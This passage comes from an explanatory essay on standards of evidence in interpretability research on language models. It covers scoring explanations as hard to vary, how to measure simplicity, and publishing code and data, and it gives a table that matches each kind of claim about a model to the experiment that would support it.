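The explanation of the Russian answers was fruitful in this sense because it led researchers to faulty data they hadn't known about. An explanation that only fits the prompts it was based on is accurate but not yet fruitful.

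The third virtue guards against excuses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it with a score:

score = log(probability of the observed results, given the explanation) − complexity of the explanation

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers this score. Suppose an explanation gives a probability of only 1 in 16 to a surprising result, such as the 91 in the addition experiment. Adding an exception that makes the result certain raises the first term by 4, using logarithms to base 2. If the exception takes 12 bits to describe, the score falls by 8, so the exception is just an excuse. If the same exception accounts for five such results, the first term rises by 20 and the score rises by 8, so the exception belongs in the explanation.

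Simplicity does not always determine which explanation to prefer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that explanations can rank differently depending on whether simplicity is measured by the number of parts, the length of a description or the length of the shortest program that produces the description. In the XOR experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers should reject a completely different account because it involves one more neuron.

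Bai and colleagues want researchers to publish their plan, code and data in a standard form along with the text, so reviewers can trace each claim to the result behind it. This would have exposed the circuit that did worse than random parts of the model, since the report's own data contradicted a confident claim in its text.

None of these proposals rewards an explanation for reading well. Taken together, they suggest that different claims about a model need different evidence:

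| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model's activity contains this information. | A probe does better on the trained model than on copies with random weights. |
| The model uses the information. | Changing that part of the activity changes the output as predicted. |
| The model uses this method and not another. | The methods predict different results for an experiment, and only one prediction is right. |
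| This circuit is the only cause of the behaviour. | The behaviour stops when researchers remove the circuit. |
| The model usually works this way. | The result holds in a random sample of prompts. |

By this standard, the Texas swap shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the Texas features to answer the Dallas question, but it does not show that the model finds the capitals of other states in the same way.
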